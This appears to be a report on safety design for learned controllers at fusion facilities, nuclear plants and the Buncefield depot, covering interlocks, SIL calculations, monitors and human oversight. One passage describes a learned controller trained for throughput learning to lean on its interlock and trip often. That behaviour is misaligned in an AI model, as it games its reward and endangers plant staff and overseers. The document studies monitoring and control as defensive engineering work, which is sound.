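ITER's toroidal field coils, which produce the main magnetic field around the ring, carry up to 68,000 amperes and store 41 gigajoules. They are superconducting, so at about −269 °C the current flows with almost no resistance. A quench begins when a short length of conductor warms up too much and regains its resistance. The current then heats it, and the warm region spreads. According to ITER's *3,000 sensors for detecting the quench*, the protection system has two to three seconds to detect a quench and act.

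The first sign of a quench is a resistive voltage in the superconducting coil, which normally has almost none. Changing magnetic fields also induce voltages in the coil, and a disruption induces large ones, so the detectors compare the voltages of matching windings. A field change affects both windings in much the same way, while a quench in one produces a difference of a fraction of a volt. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system keeps comparing the signals for a short time to rule out a false alarm.

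According to ITER's *Magnet protection system to step into the spotlight*, the detectors sample the voltage 1,000 times a second and must request a discharge within 1.5 seconds. They do this by opening the discharge loop, a circuit that carries a continuous current past all the equipment. The interruption reaches the power converters and the discharge switches almost simultaneously. A cut cable would also interrupt the current, so it would cause an unnecessary discharge rather than a missed one.

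The switches then isolate the coils from their power converters and force the current through large resistors outside the magnets. The current falls from 68,000 to about 5,000 amperes in 30 seconds. Because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the current, the resistors have by then turned more than 99% of it into heat. The plasma control system is not involved in these steps.

If the voltage detectors miss the quench, a second system can detect its effects on the helium that cools the coils, such as a temperature rise or a reversed flow. The toroidal field coils also have a third, independent system, which belongs to the safety layer and uses pressure switches to detect reversed flow. Both helium-based systems are slower than the voltage detectors, but electrical noise that masks a quench in the voltage signal would not change the helium flow.

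A fast discharge stresses the coils and reduces operating time, so ITER prefers a slower one, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, whenever the fault allows.

Engineers have begun to test this chain on real coils. ITER's *Ramping up testing* reports that the first coil reached 10,000 amperes in May 2026 and that a test of another at 34,000 amperes was in preparation. That is half the full current, at which a coil stores only a quarter of its full energy. The test facility also has no plasma, so tests there can't show whether the detectors can distinguish a quench from the electrical noise of a disruption.

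### A countdown for the plasma control system

Karkinsky and colleagues developed ITER's emergency pulse termination function. When a fault leaves time for a controlled shutdown, the function first gives the plasma control system a deadline to carry one out, because an immediate shutdown puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine.

The function has 32 counters, each linked to a protective action such as switching off the heating, triggering disruption mitigation or discharging a group of magnets. Before a discharge, every counter is stopped at 5,000 seconds, longer than any ITER discharge. A fault triggers one of 42 stop codes, and a table gives the deadline for each combination of code and action. When a counter reaches zero, the interlocks act, regardless of what the plasma control system has done by then.

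A new fault can bring forward the deadline for discharging the magnets but cannot delay it. Suppose one fault sets a 60-second deadline and a second fault arrives 20 seconds later, when 40 seconds remain. If the second fault's deadline is 10 seconds, the counter drops to 10, but if it is 50 seconds, the counter stays at 40. A stop code stays active until the discharge has ended.

This arrangement suits a learned controller. The controller may find a gentler way to shut down the plasma, and if it fails, the machine still shuts down on time. The controller can't extend the deadline because it can't change the counters. DIII-D's PACMAN, which responds to most errors by sending no command, would benefit from a similar deadline.

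The weak point is the table, which holds 42 × 32 = 1,344 deadlines. The hardware keeps two copies in error-correcting memory, but this protects only against corrupted entries. If an engineer enters 60 seconds where the magnets can tolerate only 20, both copies will be wrong. Karkinsky and colleagues plan to derive the settings from hazard analyses. They have tested a prototype, and ITER will need the finished system when it starts commissioning its magnets and control systems together.

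### A second design, at IFMIF-DONES

*The IFMIF-DONES control architecture* (Cappelli, Ambi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division for IFMIF-DONES, a neutron source still in design that will test materials for fusion power plants. An accelerator will fire a 5-megawatt beam of deuterium nuclei into flowing liquid lithium. Conventional control handles roughly 15,000 to 25,000 signals a second, machine protection 300 to 500, and the functions in the strictest safety class only about 100. The separation makes sense because engineers can examine 100 signals far more closely than 25,000.

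The main protective action is to stop the beam. A response time of 300 milliseconds is acceptable for the slow interlocks, but the beam would deliver 1.5 megajoules in that time. Most beam-stop functions therefore have to respond within 100 microseconds, which limits the energy to 500 joules, and the fastest have to respond within 30 microseconds. A direct wire from sensor to actuator could meet the 30-microsecond limit, but Cappelli and colleagues warn that it could suffer interference and would give no feedback on the state of the equipment. The alternative, linking two FPGAs, needs at least 100 microseconds.

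The safety system follows stricter rules and uses only on/off signals in its logic. A 1 means normal operation and a 0 triggers the safety function, so a power failure or a broken connection also triggers it. Critical signals don't travel over Ethernet. The subsystem that protects against plant accidents sends its status to machine protection but receives nothing from it, so a fault in the machine's interlocks can't spread to that subsystem.

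Where sensors may give false signals, the interlock uses two-out-of-three voting, which trips the plant only if at least two of three sensors signal danger. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over some period. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, the chance of missing the danger is 0.01%, but the chance of a false trip is about 2%. Two-out-of-three voting reduces the chance of a false trip to about 0.03%, while the chance of missing the danger rises to about the same figure. This slight loss of protection avoids most of the false trips that would tempt operators to disable the interlock.

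Cappelli and colleagues expect AI tools to adjust control settings and detect anomalies at IFMIF-DONES in future. These tools should not be part of the trips themselves, and the rule that safety logic must use on/off signals will probably keep them out.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 expresses the required reliability of a safety function as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The level applies to a complete function, from the sensor through the logic to the actuator. The IEC (2022) gives the example of a function that must open a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

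| SIL | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) | Risk reduction (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. A risk assessment should determine the function's safety integrity level (SIL). If a fatal accident would happen once in 10 years without protection, a function that cuts the risk 80-fold reduces the frequency to once in 800 years and falls within SIL 1.

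IFMIF-DONES adopted SIL 3 for its central machine protection without a formal risk assessment, and Cappelli and colleagues call the target arbitrary. They add that a high rating for the logic can be misleading if the rest of the chain is less reliable. For example, if the logic fails once in 10,000 demands, and the sensor and valve each fail once in 100, the whole function fails about twice in 100 demands. This puts it at SIL 1, even though the logic alone would be close to SIL 4.

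### How a learned controller changes the demand rate

For a function that rarely has to act, the calculation is simple, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* sets out:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure per demand.

Suppose a reactor needs its high-temperature trip once every two years and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. The reactor then has an unprotected event once in 2,000 years (0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 a year). If a learned controller runs the reactor closer to its limit and the demands double to one a year, the interval halves to 1,000 years, even though the trip is unchanged and still meets its specification. The plant's owner therefore has to count the demands before and after installing a learned controller.

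When a trip faces more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 uses the other measure in the table, dangerous failures per hour. It switches because the failure probability depends on how long faults go unnoticed. A trip that breaks unnoticed stays broken until the next test or demand. If it breaks once in 500 years on average and technicians test it every year, each fault lasts half a year on average. The trip is therefore out of action 0.1% of the time, which gives the 0.001 in the example.

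When demands come every month, the accident rate approaches the rate at which the trip itself breaks, once in 500 years, because a demand usually follows the break within weeks, before the annual test can reveal it. The simple formula no longer works here. It would predict 12 × 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 83 years, which is more often than the trip breaks. More frequent tests help much less in this case, so the designer needs hardware that fails less often or detects its own faults immediately. Cappelli and colleagues put IFMIF-DONES's machine protection in the frequent-demand category because they expect it to act more than once a year.

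The calculation also assumes that each test finds every fault. If the annual test finds only 90% of them and the rest remain until technicians replace the trip after ten years, the failure probability nearly doubles, from 0.001 to 0.0019. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for safety engineers, covers this effect and common-cause failure.

### Shared failures

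Two protective channels that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. The shared failures account for most of it.

| Number of channels | All fail together, no shared causes | All fail together, 5% shared causes |
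|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A third channel of the same kind would add almost no reliability. Cutting the fraction of failures that channels share from 5% to 2.5% would help much more, because two channels would then fail together only about once in 2,900 demands. ITER's backup quench detectors measure helium instead of voltage to reduce these shared failures.

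The two halves of the safety system at IFMIF-DONES have separate power supplies, and the subsystem for plant accidents has its halves in separate rooms. Machine protection also has two halves, but the current design puts their cabinets in the same room, where one fire could destroy both.

Putting the two channels in separate rooms doesn't protect against a mistake that engineers build into both. The IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Faulty specifications were the primary cause of 44%, design and implementation of 15%, and installation and commissioning of 6%. Almost two-thirds of the incidents were therefore caused primarily by mistakes made before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to rely on calculations that treat hardware faults as the main danger. Attackers have also reached a plant's safety controllers, so engineers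 have to separate the networks and maintenance computers as well as the hardware.

### The night at Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot north of London had two independent safeguards against overfilling a tank, and both failed on 11 December 2005. No AI was involved. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulators for major industrial hazards, explains what happened.

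At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, a pipeline began to deliver petrol to Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the reading stayed constant while the petrol kept rising. The tank's three high-level alarms all took their signal from that gauge, so none sounded.

The second safeguard, a separate switch near the top of the tank, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did not work either. At 05:37 petrol began to pour from the vents in the roof. There was no wind, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it and raised the alarm. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

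More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

The staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. This process safety time was long enough for even a slow human response, if anyone had known about the fault. Petrol arrived at 550 cubic metres an hour for much of the delivery, enough to fill about 9% of the tank every hour. A program that compared the level with the flow in and out could have detected the fault within minutes. But the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

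Accounts differ on whether the gauge system could have raised such an alarm. The regulators write that later versions offered one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system could already compare actual with intended movements of fuel, but that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. Either way, the depot had no working check on whether the gauge reading made sense.

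### How a test disabled the switch

When the tank was nearly full, its floating lid should have lifted a weight hanging from the switch, which would have triggered the shutdown. Technicians could raise a lever to test the circuit without filling the tank. The lever's normal position was horizontal, which left the switch working. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for switches that detected low levels. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch.

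A padlock should have held the lever horizontal between tests. The manufacturer did not explain this to the contractor that installed and maintained the switch. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After each periodic test, the technicians either left the lever in the disabled position or left it free to fall there.

The tests therefore made the switch less reliable. Engineers usually calculate reliability as if each test made a safety function as good as new. But if technicians leave the function disabled after one test in ten, it will fail at least once in ten demands on average, however good its components are. A proper test has to end with a check that the function is back in service, preferably by someone other than the tester. A better remedy is to make the wrong position impossible, and the manufacturer later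 added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping.

Fail-safe wiring would not have solved this problem. It triggers a trip when a signal is lost, but the disabled switch gave the same signal as a working switch on a tank that was not yet full.

The two safeguards were also less independent than they seemed. They used different sensors, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, the same managers failed to follow up faults in either, and nobody looked at the two together. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each increased the depot's dependence on the other.

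### Safeguards that people learn to live without

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. At that rate, the switch would be needed twice a year even if only one fault in 25 led to an overfill. That would put a backup that engineers might expect to need once in a lifetime in the standard's high-demand category, but no one had recalculated the risk.

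The supervisors had also come to use the alarms as part of normal control, to decide when to stop filling, and under pressure for space they sometimes let the level pass the highest of the three. A learned controller can come to rely on its interlock in the same way if training rewards throughput and the simulated interlock always stops the plant in time, because the controller then has no reason to avoid trips. Designers should penalize every trip heavily in training and treat frequent trips in operation as a fault in the controller.

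Other safeguards at the depot had been missing for longer. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement arrived on 1 July. A neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. Nobody had connected the red emergency stop button on the control room screen to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this.

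Bypasses are sometimes necessary. ITER's operators can override actions of the central interlock system. The rules for IFMIF-DONES allow manual overrides of safety functions only in essential cases and with the regulator's acceptance. Every bypass should have an owner and an expiry time and remain visible in the control room. In a plant with a learned controller, disabling a trip should also return control to the conventional system, because the case for using the learned controller depends on that trip.

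After the accident, the investigation board recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, together with a systematic assessment of the SIL each site needs, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Courts convicted five companies, including the manufacturer of the switch, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

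## Fission reactors and the monitor architecture written for the British regulator

The operator of a British nuclear plant has to defend its safeguards in advance, not after a fire as the companies convicted over Buncefield did. It writes a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe enough, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. British law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The main goal is to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

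ONR hired the safety consultancy Adelard, part of NCC Group, to examine how AI could fit into such a case. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) covers all kinds of AI, from document search to robots. Its general monitoring architecture maps the conditions in which a system may operate and includes recovery paths for when something goes wrong. It has no thresholds or test results, so engineers have to supply both for their own plant.

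### Why the safety case rests on the whole system

For computers in safety systems, ONR expects two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the developers worked to high standards from specification to commissioning. "Independent confidence-building measures" are thorough checks of the finished system by other people. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a trained model. Good developers find faults by comparing each stage with the one before, but no part of a trained network corresponds to a written requirement. Independent assessors can do little more than give the model inputs and check its outputs. Correct outputs at 290 °C and 300 °C do not guarantee a correct one at 295 °C, because a model's output can jump unexpectedly between neighbouring inputs.

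Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The safety case therefore also has to cover the sensors, training data, safeguards and operators around the component. For each hazard, the operator can claim that the plant tolerates any output from the AI, that other equipment or people would prevent a bad output from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

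The claim that the plant can tolerate any AI output is the most robust, because it does not depend on detecting errors. If engineers confine a valve to a range in which every position is safe, an AI controlling it can do no direct harm. A random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe, so to justify installing the AI, the operator must also show that it does the job better than a conventional alternative. This is hard to show for reactor control, where conventional controllers already work. Adelard considers optimisation particularly suitable, such as keeping temperatures steadier while the plant changes power, because engineers can limit the AI to settings they know to be safe.

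### Safe and effective regions

Adelard's map has two overlapping regions. The safe region, which engineers derive from the hazard analysis, contains all the conditions in which the plant is safe. The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier has shown that the AI works. The operational envelope, or the conditions of normal use, should lie inside both.

An oversensitive monitor can keep a reactor shut down, which is safe but produces no power. Conversely, a learned controller might hold the power exactly on target while a temperature it does not measure rises past its limit. A monitor that tracked only performance would rate this controller highly.

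A monitor is feasible only if engineers can define the operational envelope and the monitor can detect movement across the boundary early enough for something to act. A narrower envelope makes both tasks easier but reduces the AI's benefit. At the extreme, engineers could allow the AI to act only on inputs they have already tested, which would remove its ability to handle new situations.

The effective region is much harder to draw than the safe one. Physics and equipment ratings determine most safety limits, but a trained model can have pockets of bad behaviour anywhere inside its tested range. Adelard draws a smooth boundary for clarity but warns that the real one will rarely be so simple.

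The safe region also needs an inner margin. Adelard wants monitors to detect when a system approaches the boundary, but gives no method for deciding how close it may get. The recoverable set in a Simplex design provides one, so engineers who adopt Adelard's map should draw that set inside the safe region and switch to the backup controller at its edge.

### What the monitors can detect

An environment monitor checks that the inputs and surroundings match the conditions the AI was designed for. It can easily check a temperature range, but detecting unfamiliar combinations of readings is hard because the monitor needs its own model of the training data. That model is difficult to assure for the same reasons as the AI, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on it. Changing the surroundings can work better. For example, if a camera system fails in poor light, the operator can install lamps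 and a light meter. For a reactor, the equivalent might be to allow AI control only at steady power, not during start-up.

A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI. It is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so one fault can affect both the monitor and the AI. Many models output a confidence value, but engineers cannot conclude from a value of 99% that a controller is wrong one time in 100. Adelard rules out using such values in reliability calculations.

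A behaviour monitor compares the AI's outputs with fixed limits. For example, an interlock on valve positions in a cooling system can use conventional hardware. Adelard adds that some monitors may have to observe the wider system, and this point deserves more emphasis for a reactor.

Some applications allow a check before the AI's output has any effect. Conventional software could run a proposed sequence of actions on a simulated copy of the plant and reject the sequence if the simulated plant breaks a limit. The AI may then be wrong most of the time without causing harm, as long as the check is right. But Wan and colleagues' warning about repeated proposals applies to any such check.

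Every monitor also needs a planned response. Adelard expects conventional backups to be rare, because engineers who had one would have used it instead of AI, and therefore expects control to pass usually to a person. This is reasonable for reading images but too pessimistic for plant control, where a conventional controller normally exists and the learned one only improves on it. Adelard accepts elsewhere that such a backup strengthens the case for AI, if the handover works.

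### Recovery paths after a fault

In the mildest case, a brief fault pushes the system outside its normal envelope, but the system stays safe and effective and returns without intervention. If the fault persists, a monitor or a guard (a fixed limit on what the AI can do) brings the system back. If the system still leaves the safe and effective region, the remaining options are a fail-safe response or a trip by another system.

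This invented example traces one fault through these paths. A reactor runs at constant power. Coolant enters at 260 °C and leaves at 300 °C with the pump at 80% speed. A learned controller adjusts the pump to hold the outlet at 300 °C. The normal envelope for the outlet is 295 to 305 °C, and the limit of the safe region is 330 °C. A guard prevents the controller from slowing the pump below 70%, and a separate trip with its own thermometer acts at 325 °C.

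The controller's outlet thermometer starts to drift, reading 1 °C too low after one minute, 2 °C after two, and so on. The controller slows the pump to bring the reading back to 300 °C, so the true temperature rises. With the flow proportional to pump speed, the temperature rise across the reactor is

rise = 40 °C × 80 ÷ speed in %.

| Time (minutes) | Outlet reading (°C) | True outlet temperature (°C) | Pump speed (%) | Event |
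|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 80 | The drift begins |
| 3 | 300 | 303 | 74.4 | The reading is 3 °C below what the pump speed implies |
| 5 | 300 | 305 | 71.1 | The outlet reaches the edge of the normal envelope |
| 5.7 | 300 | 305.7 | 70 | The guard stops the pump from slowing further |
| 15.7 | 290 | 305.7 | 70 | The reading is 10 °C below target |

If the thermometer recovered within the first five minutes, the controller would speed the pump up again and no intervention would be needed. Otherwise, the guard would take effect while the outlet was slightly outside its normal envelope but far from danger. Without the guard, the pump would slow to about 49% after 25 minutes, when the outlet would reach 325 °C and the separate trip would shut the reactor down.

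An environment monitor that checked only ranges would miss this fault, because 300 °C is a normal reading. A health monitor would probably miss it too, since the controller receives familiar inputs. A monitor that used a simple heat balance would detect it. After three minutes, the pump speed implies an outlet temperature of 303 °C but the thermometer shows 300 °C, so a monitor with a tolerance of 3 °C would raise an alarm before the guard had to act. Buncefield had no working check of this kind.

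The response needs as much care as the detection. A conventional controller using the same thermometer would also slow the pump, so switching to it would not help. A better backup would set the pump to a fixed 80%, which returns the outlet to 300 °C without a thermometer as long as the power and inlet temperature stay constant.

The guard can also keep the pump from running at its ideal speed in normal operation. If the inlet cooled to 250 °C, the ideal speed would be 64%, but the guard would hold the pump at 70%, and the coolant would leave at about 296 °C instead of 300 °C. Engineers could lower the guard's minimum speed to 60%, but the thermometer's drift could then raise the outlet temperature to 313 °C before the guard intervened.

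### From a suspicion to a correction

People have to deal with whatever the automatic safeguards leave unresolved. Adelard divides this work into steps that start before anyone knows whether there is an error. In the example, an operator may first notice that the pump is slow for the reactor's power and mention it to the shift engineer. Staff then confirm the error by comparing two thermometers and report it to someone with the authority to act. They find the cause, stop the error from doing more harm, and correct it so that it does not recur.

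Separating suspicion from confirmation is useful because operators may not report a problem they cannot prove. Adelard wants them to challenge the system even if the investigation finds nothing wrong. The order of the later steps is less suitable for a running plant, because Adelard's diagram puts explaining the error before controlling it. An operator who waited to learn why the thermometer was wrong could use up the process safety time. Once two thermometers disagree, the pump should go to its fixed speed, and operators can look for the cause afterwards.

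One could also dispute whether the controller in this example made an error, since it did what its training rewarded, using a false reading. Adelard finds the word "error" awkward for AI and borrows medical terms, in which a cause in the data or algorithm produces a pathology that may or may not have visible symptoms. Supervisors can diagnose only what produces a symptom, and a plausible wrong output produces none, so a second thermometer or a heat balance is more useful to them than a better display of the AI's own output.

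### How much authority the AI has

Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy, and its companion *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) assigns a relative risk to each.

| Level | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts that operators interpret | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that operators must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Acts within a narrow scope, such as one actuator or one setting up to a fixed limit | Medium |
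| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several connected systems | High |

Google's first cooling system gave advice, and Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi, which operates two valves, comes close to limited control. The magnetic controller at TCV is harder to classify. It only follows a prepared plan for the plasma, but it sets 19 voltages together, and no operator could veto one in time.

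The levels are only a rough guide to risk. Advice can be dangerous if it misleads operators during a critical task, and a fully autonomous robot may be harmless in an enclosed room. Adelard therefore also grades systems by how much their failure would affect safety and how easily conventional monitors or people could detect the failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety functions is low risk if it is detectable and medium if it is not, while one with a significant effect is medium risk if detectable and high if not. The grading leaves out the AI's failure rate because engineers often have no sound way to estimate it.

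This approach builds on *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of joint principles that ONR published with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The paper sorts uses of AI by their autonomy and by the significance of a failure. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the main question is whether anyone can verify the output in time. An engineer can spend weeks checking an AI-assisted design for a safety system, but there isn't time to check the output of an AI-optimised control algorithm that way. Either the AI must work or a more robust system must limit the damage.

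### What human supervisors can do

How much human oversight a system needs, and how much is possible, depends on how critical its function is, how autonomous the AI is and how good its interface is. A fast, autonomous controller needs close oversight because its failures develop quickly, but its speed also limits supervisors to reviewing trends and logs. Adelard suggests reducing the AI's autonomy where a risk analysis shows that operators could not otherwise keep adequate control.

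Adelard describes three arrangements. With a human in command, the AI performs only specified tasks, and only on request. With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision or just the key ones. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself and a supervisor can intervene. Adelard attributes these to the EU's AI Act, but the terms come from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

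For nuclear plants, Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement. This suits maintenance advice but not continuous control. A controller that issued a command every five seconds would need 5,760 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and a person who clicked "accept" that often would soon stop reading the requests. Approval could serve as a trial stage at the Yokkaichi plant because its valves rarely needed adjusting. Learned control of faster equipment will need a supervisor on the loop and automatic protection that does not depend on that supervisor.

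Supervisors also have to judge when to intervene. Adelard points out that an AI may start a good plan with steps that look like a failure. The controller at Yokkaichi worried its operators in much the same way. Explanations from the AI would help only if they were correct and understandable, and Adelard finds that current methods do not produce such explanations.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC compare AI control with conventional control rooms, where reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits, notice when one misbehaves, and check a suspicious instrument against another. With a neural network, operators can still cross-check instruments, but they cannot memorise its logic to recognise when it misbehaves. The regulators see a risk that operators will either second-guess the AI's every action or trust it so completely that they stop monitoring it and are no longer an effective backup.

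Operators may also trust the AI too much because they have seen it handle easy cases and assume it will handle hard ones, or because they rely on its record from before the plant's conditions changed. After repeated false alarms, they trust it too little and learn to ignore real ones. Training should therefore include examples of the AI failing, particularly failures that look plausible.

Adelard's list of skills for supervisors includes general computing knowledge, an understanding of data and its biases, and an awareness of how AI systems fail. The most important skill for a plant is the ability to do the task manually or with conventional tools. Without it, an operator cannot recognise a bad command or take over. This skill fades without practice, and if a plant adopts AI so that it can use less experienced staff, they may never have learned it.

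The handover between the AI and a person needs its own design. The three regulators ask how an operator or the AI will recognise that a person needs to intervene, how control will pass to that person, and when it may return to the AI. Simplex designs raise similar questions about switching and hysteresis, but a person also uses up process safety time understanding the situation. Adelard also warns against using people as a "liability sink" by making them responsible for AI failures they cannot realistically detect.

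### The position of the British, US and Canadian regulators

The joint principles show how the three organisations reason, but they are neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not bind the others. The principles start from an old engineering rule that designers should choose the simplest technology that can do the job, because people can analyse how it fails. The best approach may therefore be to surround the AI with the simplest possible equipment that prevents unknown failures from causing harm. If conventional limits keep every possible output safe, the safety case can rely on those limits.

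CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that there is no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure. Engineers therefore have no basis for assigning a safety integrity level to a neural network. They can assign one to the trip that protects the plant from the network, but the safety case would have to assume a pessimistic demand rate at first and replace it with a measured rate later.

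Even AI outside the control loop can affect how often the protection system has to act. The regulators describe a system that sends no commands to the reactor but analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and because each turbine trip can cause a reactor trip, the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

The regulators recommend starting with existing nuclear standards and then analysing what those standards fail to cover. They do not expect agreed standards for nuclear AI soon. They accept that, for some functions, the consequences of failure may be so severe that operators would struggle to justify using AI at all.

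### The British sandbox

In regulatory sandboxing, a regulator and companies discuss a specific idea before anyone submits a formal safety case. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project that ended in March 2026. The project examined AI for inspecting welds and handling radioactive waste. Both uses rely on image analysis, and neither controls a reactor. The models learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, so they avoid many of the problems of reinforcement learning.

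In the welding case, one model would look for defects in radiographs and another would judge whether each defect needed action. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the films the AI had cleared. The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence, which matches the current industry standard. If 100 films showed actionable defects and the AI caught 90, it would clear the other ten. A radiographer who sampled 5% of the cleared films would find an average of 0.5 of those ten. Sampling can therefore show whether the AI is getting worse, but it can't be relied on to catch individual missed defects.

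One of the waste projects would use AI to pick out particular items that operators now identify by eye. The model detects about 80% of them so far, while the manual process, which combines careful inspection with radiation checks, has sent no waste to the wrong place. A conventional gamma-ray detector would provide a good independent check on the items the AI identifies, but as ONR describes it, the detector would not examine the ones the AI misses. A monitor for a plant controller has the same weakness if it runs only when the controller reports a problem.

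The participants found no fundamental reason these ideas would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that each system's safety will depend on its detailed design. ONR (2026) went further when it announced the findings in May, presenting the project as showing that operators can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing framework. Two exercises with draft safety cases for image analysis are weak evidence for that claim, and they have very little bearing on learned control.

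The sandbox also produced a recommendation that operators start with stricter controls when the AI's reliability is uncertain, and relax them only after experience shows they are unnecessary. For a reactor, as at Google and ENEOS, uneventful operation alone should not count as such experience.

### Changes after approval

A safety case for a learned controller applies to one trained version. Even the order of the training data can change the resulting model, and correcting one error may introduce other, seemingly unrelated ones. Adelard therefore expects any change to the data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation of the model. After the sandbox, ONR takes the milder view that not every change needs complete revalidation and that the amount to repeat depends on an impact assessment.

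The two views are compatible if engineers distinguish changes to the model from changes to the plant. Replacing a pump does not change the model, so engineers may need to repeat only the tests in which the new pump behaves differently. Retraining produces a new model, which they should test from the start. Weekly retraining, which PACMAN's developers consider possible at DIII-D, would be hard to reconcile with testing each new model in full.

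Continuous learning is harder still, because nobody can predict how the model will change. Adelard would limit it to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour. Neural Simplex is intended to create such an application by making its safety proof independent of the learned controller. For a reactor, the proof would then depend entirely on the switch, the backup and the plant model, and engineers would still have to show that retraining did not increase the number of handovers.

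### International standards and the EU AI Act

TR 5469 is only guidance, and Flehmig and colleagues noted that its intended successor, TS 22440, was still under development in October 2026. Until TS 22440 is published, a company that wants to show compliance has to combine older standards with its own arguments.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This would include such a component in a nuclear power station, but not in a chemical plant such as Yokkaichi. The legal duties for high-risk systems include risk management, control of training data, automatic logs, and a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system.

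These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to other EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

It will matter a great deal which plant functions count as safety components. The Act's original definition covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure would endanger people or property. A learned monitor that can trip a reactor clearly qualifies, but a learned controller behind independent trips is a less clear case, because its failure alone should not hurt anyone. If authorities exempted such controllers, the law's protection would depend on the trips being as independent as the operator believed, and Buncefield shows that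 this is a risky assumption. The Act does not apply to plants in Britain, where ONR continues to use its existing framework.

### The proposed order of deployment

Adelard recommends that operators begin with AI whose failure has little direct effect on safety, such as software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The next stage covers AI that conventional equipment can constrain, including a controller with hard limits on its outputs and monitors that detect most of its failures. It also includes an AI function that trips the plant, with a conventional trip or an operator as the backup. The main drawback of such a function is false trips, as with the disruption alarms in tokamaks.

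Later stages cover AI that conventional equipment can't fully monitor. Adelard suggests pairing a powerful neural network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that people can inspect and that can veto unsafe outputs. This pairing is weaker than a conventional monitor if both models learn from the same data. Adelard would therefore restrict this stage to systems whose failure has tolerable consequences, for example because a safe state is available. Safety-critical AI comes last, under tight restrictions and possibly only with effective human supervision.

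Adelard places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three research phases. It expects regulators to accept the first AI components for undemanding functions within about one to five years, and critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, within three to ten. ONR says research to date has found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but it sees signs that a suitable architecture could make the whole system safe enough in some applications.

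## A simulated chemical plant with language models as supervisors

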